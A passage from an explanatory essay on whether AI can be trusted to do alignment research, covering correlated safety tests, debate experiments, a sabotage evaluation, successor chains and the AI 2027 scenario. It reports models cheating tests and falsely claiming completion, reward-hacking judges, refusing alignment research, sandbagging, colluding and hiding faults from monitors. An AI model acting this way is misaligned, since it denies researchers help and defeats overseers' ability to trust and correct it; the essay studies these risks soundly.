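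Both results mean that about half of the danger remains. If H is the total hazard that builds up over time, the chance of catastrophe is

$$P = 1-e^{-H}.$$

As P falls from 75% to 51%, H falls from 1.39 to 0.71. As P falls from 25% to 14%, H falls from 0.29 to 0.15.

The best rule that Gan tested, which also cut capability research, reduced the risk by less than one further percentage point. This suggests that companies could do much more for safety without delaying new AI, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about how safety research reduces danger. Taking computing power from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, so it is a poor substitute for slowing down if alignment contains strands like the ones Soares describes.

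### Preparing the work in advance

AI labour will be of little use unless people have work ready for it. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that people should start automating safety work with the AI they already have. He finds it plausible that a period of three months to three years will largely decide whether AI turns out very well or very badly. Building a highly capable AI and asking it to "solve alignment" would be a bad use of that time because the request is too vague, people might have no good reason to trust the AI, and they might not be able to judge its plan.

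Hobbhahn thinks AI can already automate some procedures that humans have designed, even if it can't yet come up with good research ideas. Before a new model arrives, a team could prepare tests for whether it is hiding its abilities or would cooperate with other models against people. The team could also build procedures for monitoring AI systems and searching for their weaknesses. When the model arrived, the team would run the tests and then use the model in those procedures. If the useful window lasts four months and building all this takes two, preparing in advance gives the team four months to use the model instead of two.

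He also wants researchers to write up well-defined projects to give to AI later, along with measures of success that are hard to game. This should work best for research that many agents can do in parallel. The experiments by Chen and colleagues illustrate what such preparation makes possible, because people had already described the ten failures and developed tests for them.

Other preparations have to start early because AI won't speed them up much. Improving a data centre's physical security can take months or years, and so can changing how a company's staff think about risk. Safety researchers may also have to persuade their company to give them chips that everyone else wants.

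Hobbhahn asks what safety method could turn $1 billion of computing power into a predictable increase in safety. Without a good answer, raising safety's share from 6% to 50% might achieve very little. He suggests testing candidate methods on a small scale. A new organisation with $2.5 million could spend $1 million on staff, $1.1 million on experiments and $400,000 on a series of runs, each twice as expensive as the last. If safety improved predictably with spending, the funder would pay for larger runs. If it didn't, the organisation could close or try something else.

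He expects AI as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still thinks the work is worth doing, because a head start of a few months would let people use each AI system to make the next one safer without delay.

A commenter worried that automating the experimental side of alignment without its theoretical foundations could set off rapid self-improvement before anyone had a theory that would still work for superintelligence. The commenter thought automating research on models' inner workings was especially risky, presumably because the same understanding can help people build more capable models. Hobbhahn's expectations give this objection some support. He thinks inventing an entirely new way to study those inner workings will be much harder to automate than the typical capability project, partly because researchers have struggled for years to agree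 on how to judge such methods.

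## Whether alignment research done by AI can be trusted

Estimates of how much alignment work fits into the useful window assume the work is correct. In the story of the six quiet years, fifty thousand copies of an AI could spend the whole time building tests for hidden goals. If a scheming system can pass those tests, people may be worse off than with no tests, because they will trust the results and deploy the next system.

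*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) describes three ways a company could fail when it uses one AI to help align the next. The AI might be scheming and sabotage the research. The AI and its human colleagues might do honest work but find no solution, in which case the company would know it had failed and could stop. Or the research might look convincing but contain errors nobody detects, so the company wrongly believes it has succeeded. Most of the paper's argument concerns undetected errors, which could ruin the plan even if no AI were working against it.

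Carlsmith divides the failures by whether a company ever gets an alignment MVP, an AI that does alignment research as well as the top human experts. If it does, it may not get enough research done in time, or no amount of research at that level may be enough. If it doesn't, the AI may lack the ability, or people may fail to get a capable AI to do the research. He discusses one reason for this last failure at greatest length, which is that people may be unable to evaluate the work. The AI might then learn to play to its evaluators' biases or to cheat on their checks, or the evaluators might have no idea how to judge its results.

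### Why errors could go unnoticed

Before a company puts a new AI to work, it needs an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the AI isn't scheming. Researchers can't measure this directly without putting the AI in a position to do serious harm and waiting to see what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately given bad goals, and signals from inside the model. Then they have to judge how far to trust these proxies. For example, a lie detector might work well on a model trained to lie but not on a more capable AI that had learned to deceive by itself.

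That is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues add that it is hard to supervise. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People would struggle to define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they can easily tell whether an AI has recognised one. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically wrong. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory.

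A company that is too optimistic about an AI's safety may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic. Physicists were wrong about the aether for decades without that risk. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that alignment research may lack tasks where people can safely try something, see what happens and learn from it. People can still learn some things from present systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed how they train and monitor models after the break-ins of 2026. But those lessons came from AIs that couldn't take over, and people will have to judge whether they apply to one that can.

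AI already makes false claims about its own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports of how models behaved on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. The rates on ordinary tasks could be much lower. But people knew that any claim to have completed these tasks was false, and they wouldn't know that about a claim to have answered an open research question.

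Human researchers also make mistakes and exaggerate, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch. Developers train AI to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive training will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. AIs also make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file whose name gives away its purpose, and the model under test could read the name. Agents that share the same training are likely to share the same errors. AIs can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and may overlook connections between papers. Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

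In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, humans designed the score, and the agents still found ways to raise it without solving the problem. The damage could spread once agents start to design the scores as well, because any hidden flaw in a score will affect all the research that relies on it.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper, argues that science can work without individual scientists having excellent judgement, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few similar ones, did most of a field's research, the field would lose that protection. He also doubts that reviewers can solve the problem by checking only the parts that require judgement, because an agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements about what to plot and which patterns to mention, too many for reviewers to check them all.

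These are reasons to expect trouble, but Bowkis and colleagues don't show how often AI research misleads reviewers compared with human research of the same quality. People who know the danger can trust AI research less. If they give a thousand AI papers the weight of one good human paper, a million AI papers will count as a thousand good human ones. That would protect them from some false confidence, but they would get far less out of the useful window than the amount of AI labour suggests, and a company in a race would have a reason to be less strict about this.

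### Five tests that can fail together

A safety assessment can also be wrong when every piece of research in it is sound. Suppose 40% of the systems that a company might train would be schemers, and the company gives each system five tests. A system that isn't scheming always passes. Each test misses a schemer 20% of the time. If *m* is the chance that a schemer passes all five tests, then the chance that a system is scheming after it has passed them is

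$$\frac{0.4m}{0.4m+0.6}.$$

If the tests fail independently, *m* is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, and the chance that the system is scheming is about 0.02%. If they all miss the same schemers, the last four tests add no evidence, so *m* is 0.2 and the chance is about 12%. That is more than 500 times as high, though the company sees the same five passes in both cases.

Real tests are probably in between. The table includes two cases in which a few schemers can beat every test, perhaps because they always recognise when they are being tested, and the tests fail independently on the rest. In every row, each test alone misses 20% of schemers.

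| How the tests fail | Chance that a schemer passes all five | Chance that a system that passed is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 1% of schemers beat every test | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 5% of schemers beat every test | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| All together | 20% | 12% |

Even if only one schemer in a hundred can beat every test, the risk is about 30 times what the company would calculate by assuming independence. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because that 1% would pass them too. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, similarly argues that when each protective barrier is unlikely to fail on its own, even a small chance of a common cause of failure can account for most of the risk that they all fail.

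Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this to methods for making AI safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together, which is worse than using a single method that fails 1% of the time. From a theoretical comparison of seven methods, they tentatively conclude that many share the same weaknesses, though there is also a good deal of variation. They therefore want researchers to favour methods that fail in unusual ways, often even over methods that fail less.

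Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed on the same tests far more often than expected by chance. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable. The experiment tested programs rather than safety assessments, but the programs had clear specifications and tests, and safety researchers often have neither.

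Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. All ten might assume that an AI's behaviour is best understood through the character it has learned to play. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong together. The human reviewers may also share a bias. Some connections are hard to find by comparing papers two at a time. For example, if someone flips two coins and writes down both results and whether they match, any two of these three facts are unrelated, but together they determine the third.

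The connections between papers can also change without warning. Many papers might reasonably leave out the possibility of an AI manipulating its own training, because no current AI can do it. If the next AI can, the conclusions of all those papers will stop holding at the same time.

A company could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to keep track of, but it would have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new papers that summarize the findings of a large body of research. Another agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. The accuracy of its predictions would show how much information the new papers had preserved. Humans would have much less to read, but they would still not know whether the original research shared a false assumption.

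### Checking the work and checking the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as the claims in a physics textbook, from evaluating the process that produced it, such as the writers' training and the peer review. Most real judgements, including judgements of research, combine the two. In his example, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence, because he could more easily have invented it.

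Researchers usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work. They have less evidence of this about an AI, so they have to check its output more carefully. They might recognise a correct solution to alignment from a colleague and still accept a false one from an AI. This weakens the otherwise appealing argument that if humans could solve alignment by themselves, they could also recognise a solution.

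Companies that want AI to design products or cure diseases also have to judge work that has no simple score, so they have commercial reasons to get better at judging it. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this. But a company whose product fails can usually try again. Companies may also automate AI research first and turn to biology only when their systems are already far more dangerous, so alignment researchers waiting for their methods of judging such work would get them late.

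Carlsmith would start with empirical alignment research, because people have judged experimental science fairly well. Even when no single score measures success, researchers can test an interpretation by predicting the result of the next experiment. Experiments on AI are also unusually convenient, because researchers can look inside a model and change it, repeat experiments at computer speed, and often use fewer chips than capability researchers do. He admits that this last advantage would disappear if scheming began in the longest and most compute-intensive phase of training, because researchers would then have to repeat that phase many times.

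He thinks large amounts of empirical work could make it easier to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields could then try to reach those results with the AI's help, and the researchers would learn which ways of working with it led non-experts to the right answer. For philosophy, they could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and see which methods helped readers find them. For forecasting, they could ask an AI about events that happened after its training data ended.

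Pfau's point about hidden judgements applies to this plan, because agents make such judgements in empirical work too. Repeating an experiment may expose a wrong judgement about an ordinary model, but it is less likely to expose one about how a future, more dangerous AI will behave. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. But he is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require more new conceptual work than humans can do without much AI help.

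### Trusting AI to generalise

If people can't check a task well enough to train an AI on it, they can train the AI on a similar task that they can check, and hope that what it learns carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to score. An AI that did this well might have learned a lot about what makes models honest. But it might only have learned how models behave in those tests, and if the tests don't measure honesty, its predictions won't either.

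AI has become good at some fuzzy tasks, including writing, so it isn't unreasonable to hope that training on checkable tasks will also produce good judgement where human feedback is misleading. But skill at writing is weak evidence for this. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can usually recognise good writing, so developers could train for it with human feedback.

Researchers can study how an AI generalises to problems they can't check by testing it on problems whose answers they know. Carlsmith describes three levels of physics problems, of which people can check only the first two. Researchers train an AI on the first level and test it on the second, as evidence of how well it would do on the third. Such an experiment takes few resources, and researchers could repeat it in many fields. But the AI may generalise differently from the second level to the third than from the first to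 the second. An AI that knew which answers people could check might also behave well on the second level because people could check its answers there.

Better tools for seeing inside AI might help people tell whether an AI was trying its hardest to do good research. If it was, they would have some reason to trust work they couldn't check themselves, though the AI could still make honest mistakes.

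### Helping people to judge

The other remedy is *scalable oversight*, in which AI helps people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. An AI might break a long argument into steps that a person can check, or two AIs might argue about the work in front of a judge. Proponents of debate hope that a flaw is easier to see once a debater has pointed it out, and that lies are harder to defend than the truth.

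Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems with known answers. They trained one model to play both "Alice", who wrote a solution, and "Bob", who argued against it. A weaker model, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

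When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Her scores kept rising, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training her on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of what she lost by learning from a weak judge. The higher peak is a small gain. It matters more that her accuracy didn't fall afterwards, because on a real research task nobody would have the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training.

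The experiment worked only because the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticism. Without a limit, he soon won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports that even with the limit, he sometimes wrote in capital letters and insisted that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. A short limit keeps Bob from overwhelming the judge, but it may also keep him from explaining a subtle mistake, the kind that matters most in alignment research.

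A smaller experiment with other models had a similar problem. *Research update*, which describes debate as a way to train AIs that do alignment research, reports that the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, it agreed with a solution at first, then attacked it in the last round, when its opponent could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. But the solutions still improved, and developers would normally keep only those and discard the rest of the debate.

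*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found that longer debates made judges harder to fool, but choosing the best responses from both sides worked no better than choosing them from the proposer alone. Pfau found that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, and that picking the most damaging critique added little, except in one coding experiment. Averaging removes random errors but not errors that all the critiques share, so this result is less encouraging for safety assessments than for mathematics.

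Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in scalable oversight, which breaks hard questions into smaller ones. First, some of the smaller questions will still require judgement. For example, breaking up the question of how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next AI may make it easier, but experts could still disagree about the parts. Second, the answers are hard to combine. Debate works best when a conclusion follows from a chain of steps, because one false step is enough to invalidate the argument. A safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates, and existing oversight methods don't track how the errors in those estimates are related.

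Carlsmith himself doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if AIs split it into small questions and debated each one. But he points out that at first people only need to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

Researchers can measure whether oversight helps with tasks that are easy for an expert and hard for everyone else. Non-experts would judge the work with AI's help, and experts would then check how often those judgments were right. Bowkis and colleagues propose doing the same for safety research, using finished projects that the AI hasn't seen. This would be much closer to overseeing alignment research than a test in mathematics, but it would cover only questions that some human can already answer.

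### Training AI to seek the truth

People may not need to recognise the right answer if they can recognise good reasoning. Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* responds to the worry that an AI trained by confused people will only repeat their confusion. Clymer proposes that graders score how well an AI responds to evidence and whether it notices important uncertainties. He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving.

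Developers would choose questions on which they have no strong opinions, so that graders don't reward agreement. Clymer suggests asking about the effect of student loan policies on university enrolment, for example, but not whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways. When the developers had to decide whether to deploy a new model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate, then give a combined answer. The developers could test the method first by leaving everything after 2020 out of the training data and checking whether the agents made superhuman forecasts or rediscovered important results.

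According to Clymer, this works only if the agents start out roughly as earnest as human researchers and stay that way as their work becomes too hard for people to grade. He hopes they could monitor one another and correct any that went wrong. His standard is that their advice should be better than what people would have concluded without it, even if it is somewhat biased.

Critics in the comments thought Clymer had underestimated the worry. One explained that "slop", a common word for poor AI research, means work with flaws so subtle that it is hard to tell from good work. Clymer answered that agents that really tried to find such flaws would find them, at least to the extent that humans could. Another critic doubted that the agents would keep one another honest, arguing that many possible AIs fall between one that earnestly tries to help and one that plots against people. An AI might be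 unsure what it wants, for example, or have goals that depend on its surroundings, and a group of such AIs might drift in any direction. Clymer replied that humans are just as messy, but their institutions still tend to correct mistakes over time. The critic thought AI goals could go wrong in far stranger ways than human goals, which people have had thousands of years to get used to.

Clymer's method is more promising than asking graders to judge conclusions, because people can often spot a bad argument on a subject they know little about. But it is still hard for people to check whether an AI has weighed the evidence properly. And if the agents all start from one model and differ only slightly in training, they could make the same mistakes, so their agreement could add little evidence. The tests on old data would help show whether the agents had good judgement, but not whether they would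 answer honestly about deploying their own successor.

### If the AI is scheming

All of these remedies work less well, or not at all, on an AI that is scheming. Two scheming debaters could work together to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore assume that debate training starts with AIs that don't already collude. A schemer could also mislead people about how it generalises by behaving well whenever they could check.

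In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage in four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. Its tasks included producing training data or choosing a monitor, often to make a model less inclined to protect itself. In some cases, the model it was helping to change had the same name as the assistant. The researchers found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some attempts, but people read a sample of these and found that every one in the sample was a false alarm.

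The early Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with alignment research, especially research that would make models less autonomous. Open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, but it still leaves alignment researchers with less help.

The result doesn't rule out sabotage. In 26.5% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test, rising to 36.3% when it could reason first. The rates for the early version of Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues also point out that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would notice. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) agrees that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, but found that auditors have trouble catching sabotage.

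Carlsmith argues that a scheming AI needs much stricter checks than one that makes honest mistakes. A manager's review may catch an employee's ordinary bugs but miss one the employee hid on purpose. Science has a good record of correcting errors, but scientists have seldom had colleagues who were trying to make the whole field fail. A scheming AI can also hold back its best work, and no check of the finished research will reveal that.

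He sees three ways to automate alignment research anyway. First, the AIs may not turn out to be schemers. He thought this plausible in April 2025 because he considered existing models quite unlikely to be scheming, and the first AIs able to do the research might resemble them. Second, an AI can carry out a limited experiment without long-term goals of its own or much knowledge of its situation. Third, developers may be able to detect scheming, or prevent it with the help of weaker AIs, even if Rogero and others are right to expect that any AI that can do serious science will start asking what it really wants.

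The remaining option is to rely on AI control to get research out of AIs that are, or might be, scheming. Carlsmith finds this frightening and thinks a company in that position should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If it went ahead, it would need to check the research without relying on the AI's good intentions, get the AI to do its best work, and keep it from doing harm in other ways. He is more hopeful about using this approach for experiments than for conceptual work, because people can repeat an experiment. He would use such AIs as briefly as possible, mainly to learn how to rule out scheming in later systems.

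## Using each generation to align the next

Unless AI progress stalls or someone stops it, people won't have six years to study one generation of AI before the next arrives. They might still stay safe if each generation aligned the next. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues for this possibility. Its author considers an AI takeover plausible but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident that one will happen.

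### The argument by induction

The post starts from what its author takes to be the book's main argument. Developers train AI on tasks they can grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster. A much more capable AI would later have options it never had in training, so developers couldn't have trained it not to take them. For example, it might be able to replace people with puppets that keep telling it how helpful it is. This later situation differs so much from training that nobody can predict what the AI will do.

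The proposed answer is to avoid any jump that large. Suppose developers have a trustworthy AI that is about as capable as a human expert. They ask it to build a successor that is slightly more capable and equally trustworthy. The successor does the same, and so on up to superintelligence. This is like a proof by induction, where a claim holds for every number if it holds for the first and always carries over from each number to the next. No AI in the chain has to align one vastly smarter than itself. Each generation's work is harder to check than the previous generation's, but the AIs that check it are also better and more productive.

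A weaker AI would have to train a stronger one. Suppose an AI can do research projects that take a human expert 12 months, and people ask it to build an AI they can trust with 24-month projects. Several weaker agents could split the grading of one stronger agent. They could also collect hard forecasting questions from the past and score the stronger agent's predictions against answers that only they can see. But the weaker agents can build the trustworthy 24-month AI only if building it would take a human expert no more than 12 months.

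These tricks work best for measuring ability. Historical records contain the answers to old forecasting questions, but they don't reveal whether a new AI is trustworthy.

### Getting a first system that people can trust

The strictest standard in the post is the "god emperor test". An AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could do anything it liked. Most people would fail, including some who seem kind. The author had a college friend who said that, given the chance, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

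The author therefore suggests a lower standard for the first AI, which would only have to follow instructions on research projects similar to those in its training. Such an AI might be able to make its successor secretly loyal to itself. But to do that, it would have to disobey instructions on a familiar kind of task, where its training is a better guide to its behavior than it would be if people put the AI in charge of an army.

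Some evidence suggests that obedience carries over to new situations. Models that learned to follow instructions by answering questions in English also follow instructions in other languages and in programming. The author has tried to confuse Claude with strange ethical dilemmas and found its answers remarkably like those of a trustworthy person. These signs are encouraging, but none of these models had a realistic chance to take over.

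Holden Karnofsky has argued that people might get a safe first system partly by luck. He expected danger by default but didn't consider it certain. When he made the argument, developers trained models mostly to predict human text, with very little reinforcement learning. Models could therefore pick up many human concepts and had few opportunities to learn that deceiving people works. He also suggested simple safeguards that might work on AIs of roughly human ability, such as training other AIs to argue that a model is dangerous. Developers could also train a model on its own internal states. This might teach the model to disguise them, but that might be too difficult for an AI at that level.

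Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grew. But he expected training to become less favourable, and it has. By 2026, reinforcement learning was a major part of training, and some of Anthropic's training environments had rewarded cheating. These changes make his case for an easy first step weaker than when he made it.

One commenter on the post objected that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, so an AI people could trust with a year of research would already be close to a solution to alignment. The author replied that the first AIs at that level might or might not scheme, and that nobody has strong evidence either way. Another commenter, who had helped test OpenAI models for covert misbehaviour, agreed that current models don't scheme consistently but pointed out that training had reduced the misbehaviour without eliminating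 it. He added that even if the measured rate fell to zero, researchers wouldn't know whether they had solved the problem.

The post treated rare scheming as less worrying because, in its author's experience, models that rarely scheme usually report one another. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against relying on this, since investigators found no agent that had alerted a human.

### How small the steps should be

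Smaller steps make each successor easier to oversee, but they mean more steps, each of which can fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games in which one AI tries to get past another guarding against it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

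The researchers used four games: a debate before a judge, the party game Mafia (in which a group tries to find the liar among them), hiding a flaw in a program, and a role-played escape from an AI company. They then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the last AI were 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer. With the best number of steps, the chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaw and 9.4% for the escape. The debate result looks better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

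The games were simple and the researchers had told the models to be deceptive, so these percentages are a poor guide to real oversight. The mathematics is more useful. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of steps, and a the overseer's advantage when it faces an AI of its own general ability. If each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at both attack and defence, the chance that every step succeeds is

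$$P = \left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(D/n-a)/400}}\right)^n.$$

The table shows the results for a gap of 800 points.

| Number of steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | Overseer has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 9% | under 0.01% |

With the 400-point advantage, four steps are best, and twenty are no better than one. Without an advantage, the overseer has at best an even chance against an AI of its own ability, so extra steps only add chances to lose. If the advantage were 1,200 points, four steps would succeed almost 99% of the time. In this model, small steps help only if overseers start with a large advantage. Real overseers have some advantage, since they can look inside an AI, erase its memory and run the same test a thousand times.

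The balance between attackers and defenders may also change from one generation to the next. When the task was to hide a flaw in a program, greater general ability helped attackers more than defenders. Engels and colleagues found that two steps of oversight worked best when the gap in ability was moderate, but one step worked best when it was large.

### What happens over ten generations

A commenter on the inductive argument wondered how much alignment would be lost at each step. If there is a 98% chance of it surviving each time, the commenter pointed out, the chance that the whole plan works is easy to calculate. Let f be the chance that the first system is trustworthy and p the chance that each generation aligns the next. After ten successors, the chance that every one of them is aligned is

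$$P = f \times p^{10}.$$

| Chance that the first system is trustworthy | p = 95% | p = 98% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| 90% | 54% | 74% | 81% |
| 70% | 42% | 57% | 63% |
| 50% | 30% | 41% | 45% |

If each generation has a 95% chance of successfully aligning the next, the chance of a failure over ten generations is about 40%, even if the first system is certainly sound. If the first system has only a 50% chance of being trustworthy, the overall chance of success can't exceed 50%, even if every later step works perfectly.

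Engels and colleagues also calculate how many generations it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. If the chance of keeping control is 95% per generation, it takes 13.5 generations, and if it is 99%, it takes 69. At 95%, that is almost seven years if a generation lasts six months, but about a year and a half if it lasts six weeks. Faster progress doesn't by itself make it riskier to reach a given level of capability, because it may take the same number of generations. It does increase the risk if developers have less time to check each one, which is a reason to pause between generations.

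### Why the links may not be independent

Multiplying the chances is correct if each one is the chance that a generation is aligned given that all the earlier ones were. But using the same figure for every generation is doubtful.

The 60% estimate could be too pessimistic. All ten generations might use one alignment method, and the main uncertainty might be whether that method works at all. If there is a 95% chance that it works in every generation and a 5% chance that it works in none, then the chance that all ten generations are aligned is 95%. Although shared causes of failure make a set of safety tests less reliable, they can make a chain more reliable. Every link has to hold, so for the same failure rate per link, it is better if the links all fail together.

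It could also be too optimistic. Nine successes with AIs that can't fool their overseers are weak evidence about the first AI that can fool them. If the first nine links each have a 99% chance of holding and the tenth has a 50% chance, the chance that all ten hold is about 46%. People who looked only at the first nine would expect the tenth to be just as safe.

### Repairing old faults or hiding them

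The calculation also assumes that a broken link stays broken, but a later generation might repair it. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes an argument for this by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. An AI generally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of what people want, the distortion will probably persist or get worse. Christiano expects a *corrigible* AI, one that helps people correct it, to prefer successors that share its overseers' preferences, even if its own still differ from theirs. It would then have a reason to build a successor better aligned than itself.

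Suppose a sound generation has a 5% chance of producing a faulty successor, and a faulty generation has a chance *c* of producing a sound one. If *s* is the chance that one generation is sound, the chance for the next is

$$0.95s + c(1-s).$$

The tenth successor of a sound system has a 60% chance of being sound if c is zero, 73% if c is 10%, and 91% if c is 50%. So even an unreliable ability to repair faults makes a big difference, as long as no faulty generation does something irreversible first.

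Which faults get repaired depends on what people and AIs can detect. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes Christiano's picture as an abstract version of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, work out what went wrong and fix it. An AI that isn't corrigible will usually have a reason to interfere with this process. If such an AI runs the tests on its successor, it can leave in the faults that suit it and remove the ones that people would notice. Each generation could then do better on the tests than the last while the hidden faults got worse.

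However well AIs repair ordinary faults, the danger of scheming remains. If each generation has even a 1% chance of becoming a schemer that passes on its goals undetected, there is about a 10% chance that this happens within ten generations.

### The broken chain in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain plans to train Agent-3 to follow the Spec, a document that sets out how the company's AIs should behave. It then plans to test whether the training worked before using Agent-3 to help align the next generation.

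The training partly works. Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone, but it tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, even when it isn't. It is honest only about things that the training process could check. The tests are inconclusive, because Agent-3's behaviour would look much the same whether it were aligned or waiting for an opportunity. OpenBrain has no specific evidence that anything is wrong, so it moves on to the third step.

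Agent-3 more or less tries to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but it fails for much the same reasons that OpenBrain's staff failed with Agent-3. It can't judge well enough whether it is succeeding, and the decision-makers won't give up enough capability for safety. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, but a huge amount of further training, most of it aimed at success on difficult tasks, gradually changes its goals. Agent-4 also thinks in a form that Agent-3 can't read, and it can make itself look good to Agent-3.

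All three premises of the inductive argument fail here. The first link is unsound, the step to Agent-4 is large, and the intended goals are not preserved. These failures don't require any sabotage by Agent-3. The story can't show how likely such a failure is, but it shows that good intentions in one generation aren't enough to align the next.

Agent-3 still helps catch Agent-4. It finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been putting part of its ability into doing those tasks badly. An AI that can't align its successor may therefore still be able to give people a useful warning about it, if they are willing to act on evidence short of proof.

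In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts a new chain with an AI called Safer-1. According to *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it thinks in English, so people can monitor it by reading its reasoning. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding, while people read the experiment reports and argue about whether it is safe to continue.

### Can a human-level AI solve the problem?

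On page 190 of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan. They argue that a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment either, and would admit this if it were honest. An AI that could solve it, they say, would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and people shouldn't build or trust such an AI before solving alignment.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that the first AI doesn't have to be a genius. Developers need agents they can trust with one-year research projects. Thousands of these agents might together be smarter than any genius, but the paper calls it unlikely that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. The agents also wouldn't have to align a superintelligence, only a slightly better version of themselves.

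This is a good reply if alignment problems change gradually as AI improves. One commenter doubted that they do. A method that stops models from making up facts, for example, may be little help in stopping them from flattering users. The commenter also compared alignment to computer security, where engineers never run out of holes to fix because each new feature creates more. If an entirely new problem appears at some level of capability, such as when an AI can first tell every test from real use, taking smaller steps won't give earlier generations a chance to practise on it.

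### The last alignment work that humans do

Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, has a more basic objection to full automation. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". If people build an AI that does all later alignment research without them, building it is their last alignment work. The combined system they start is either aligned with humanity or it isn't, and they have no further say in what follows.

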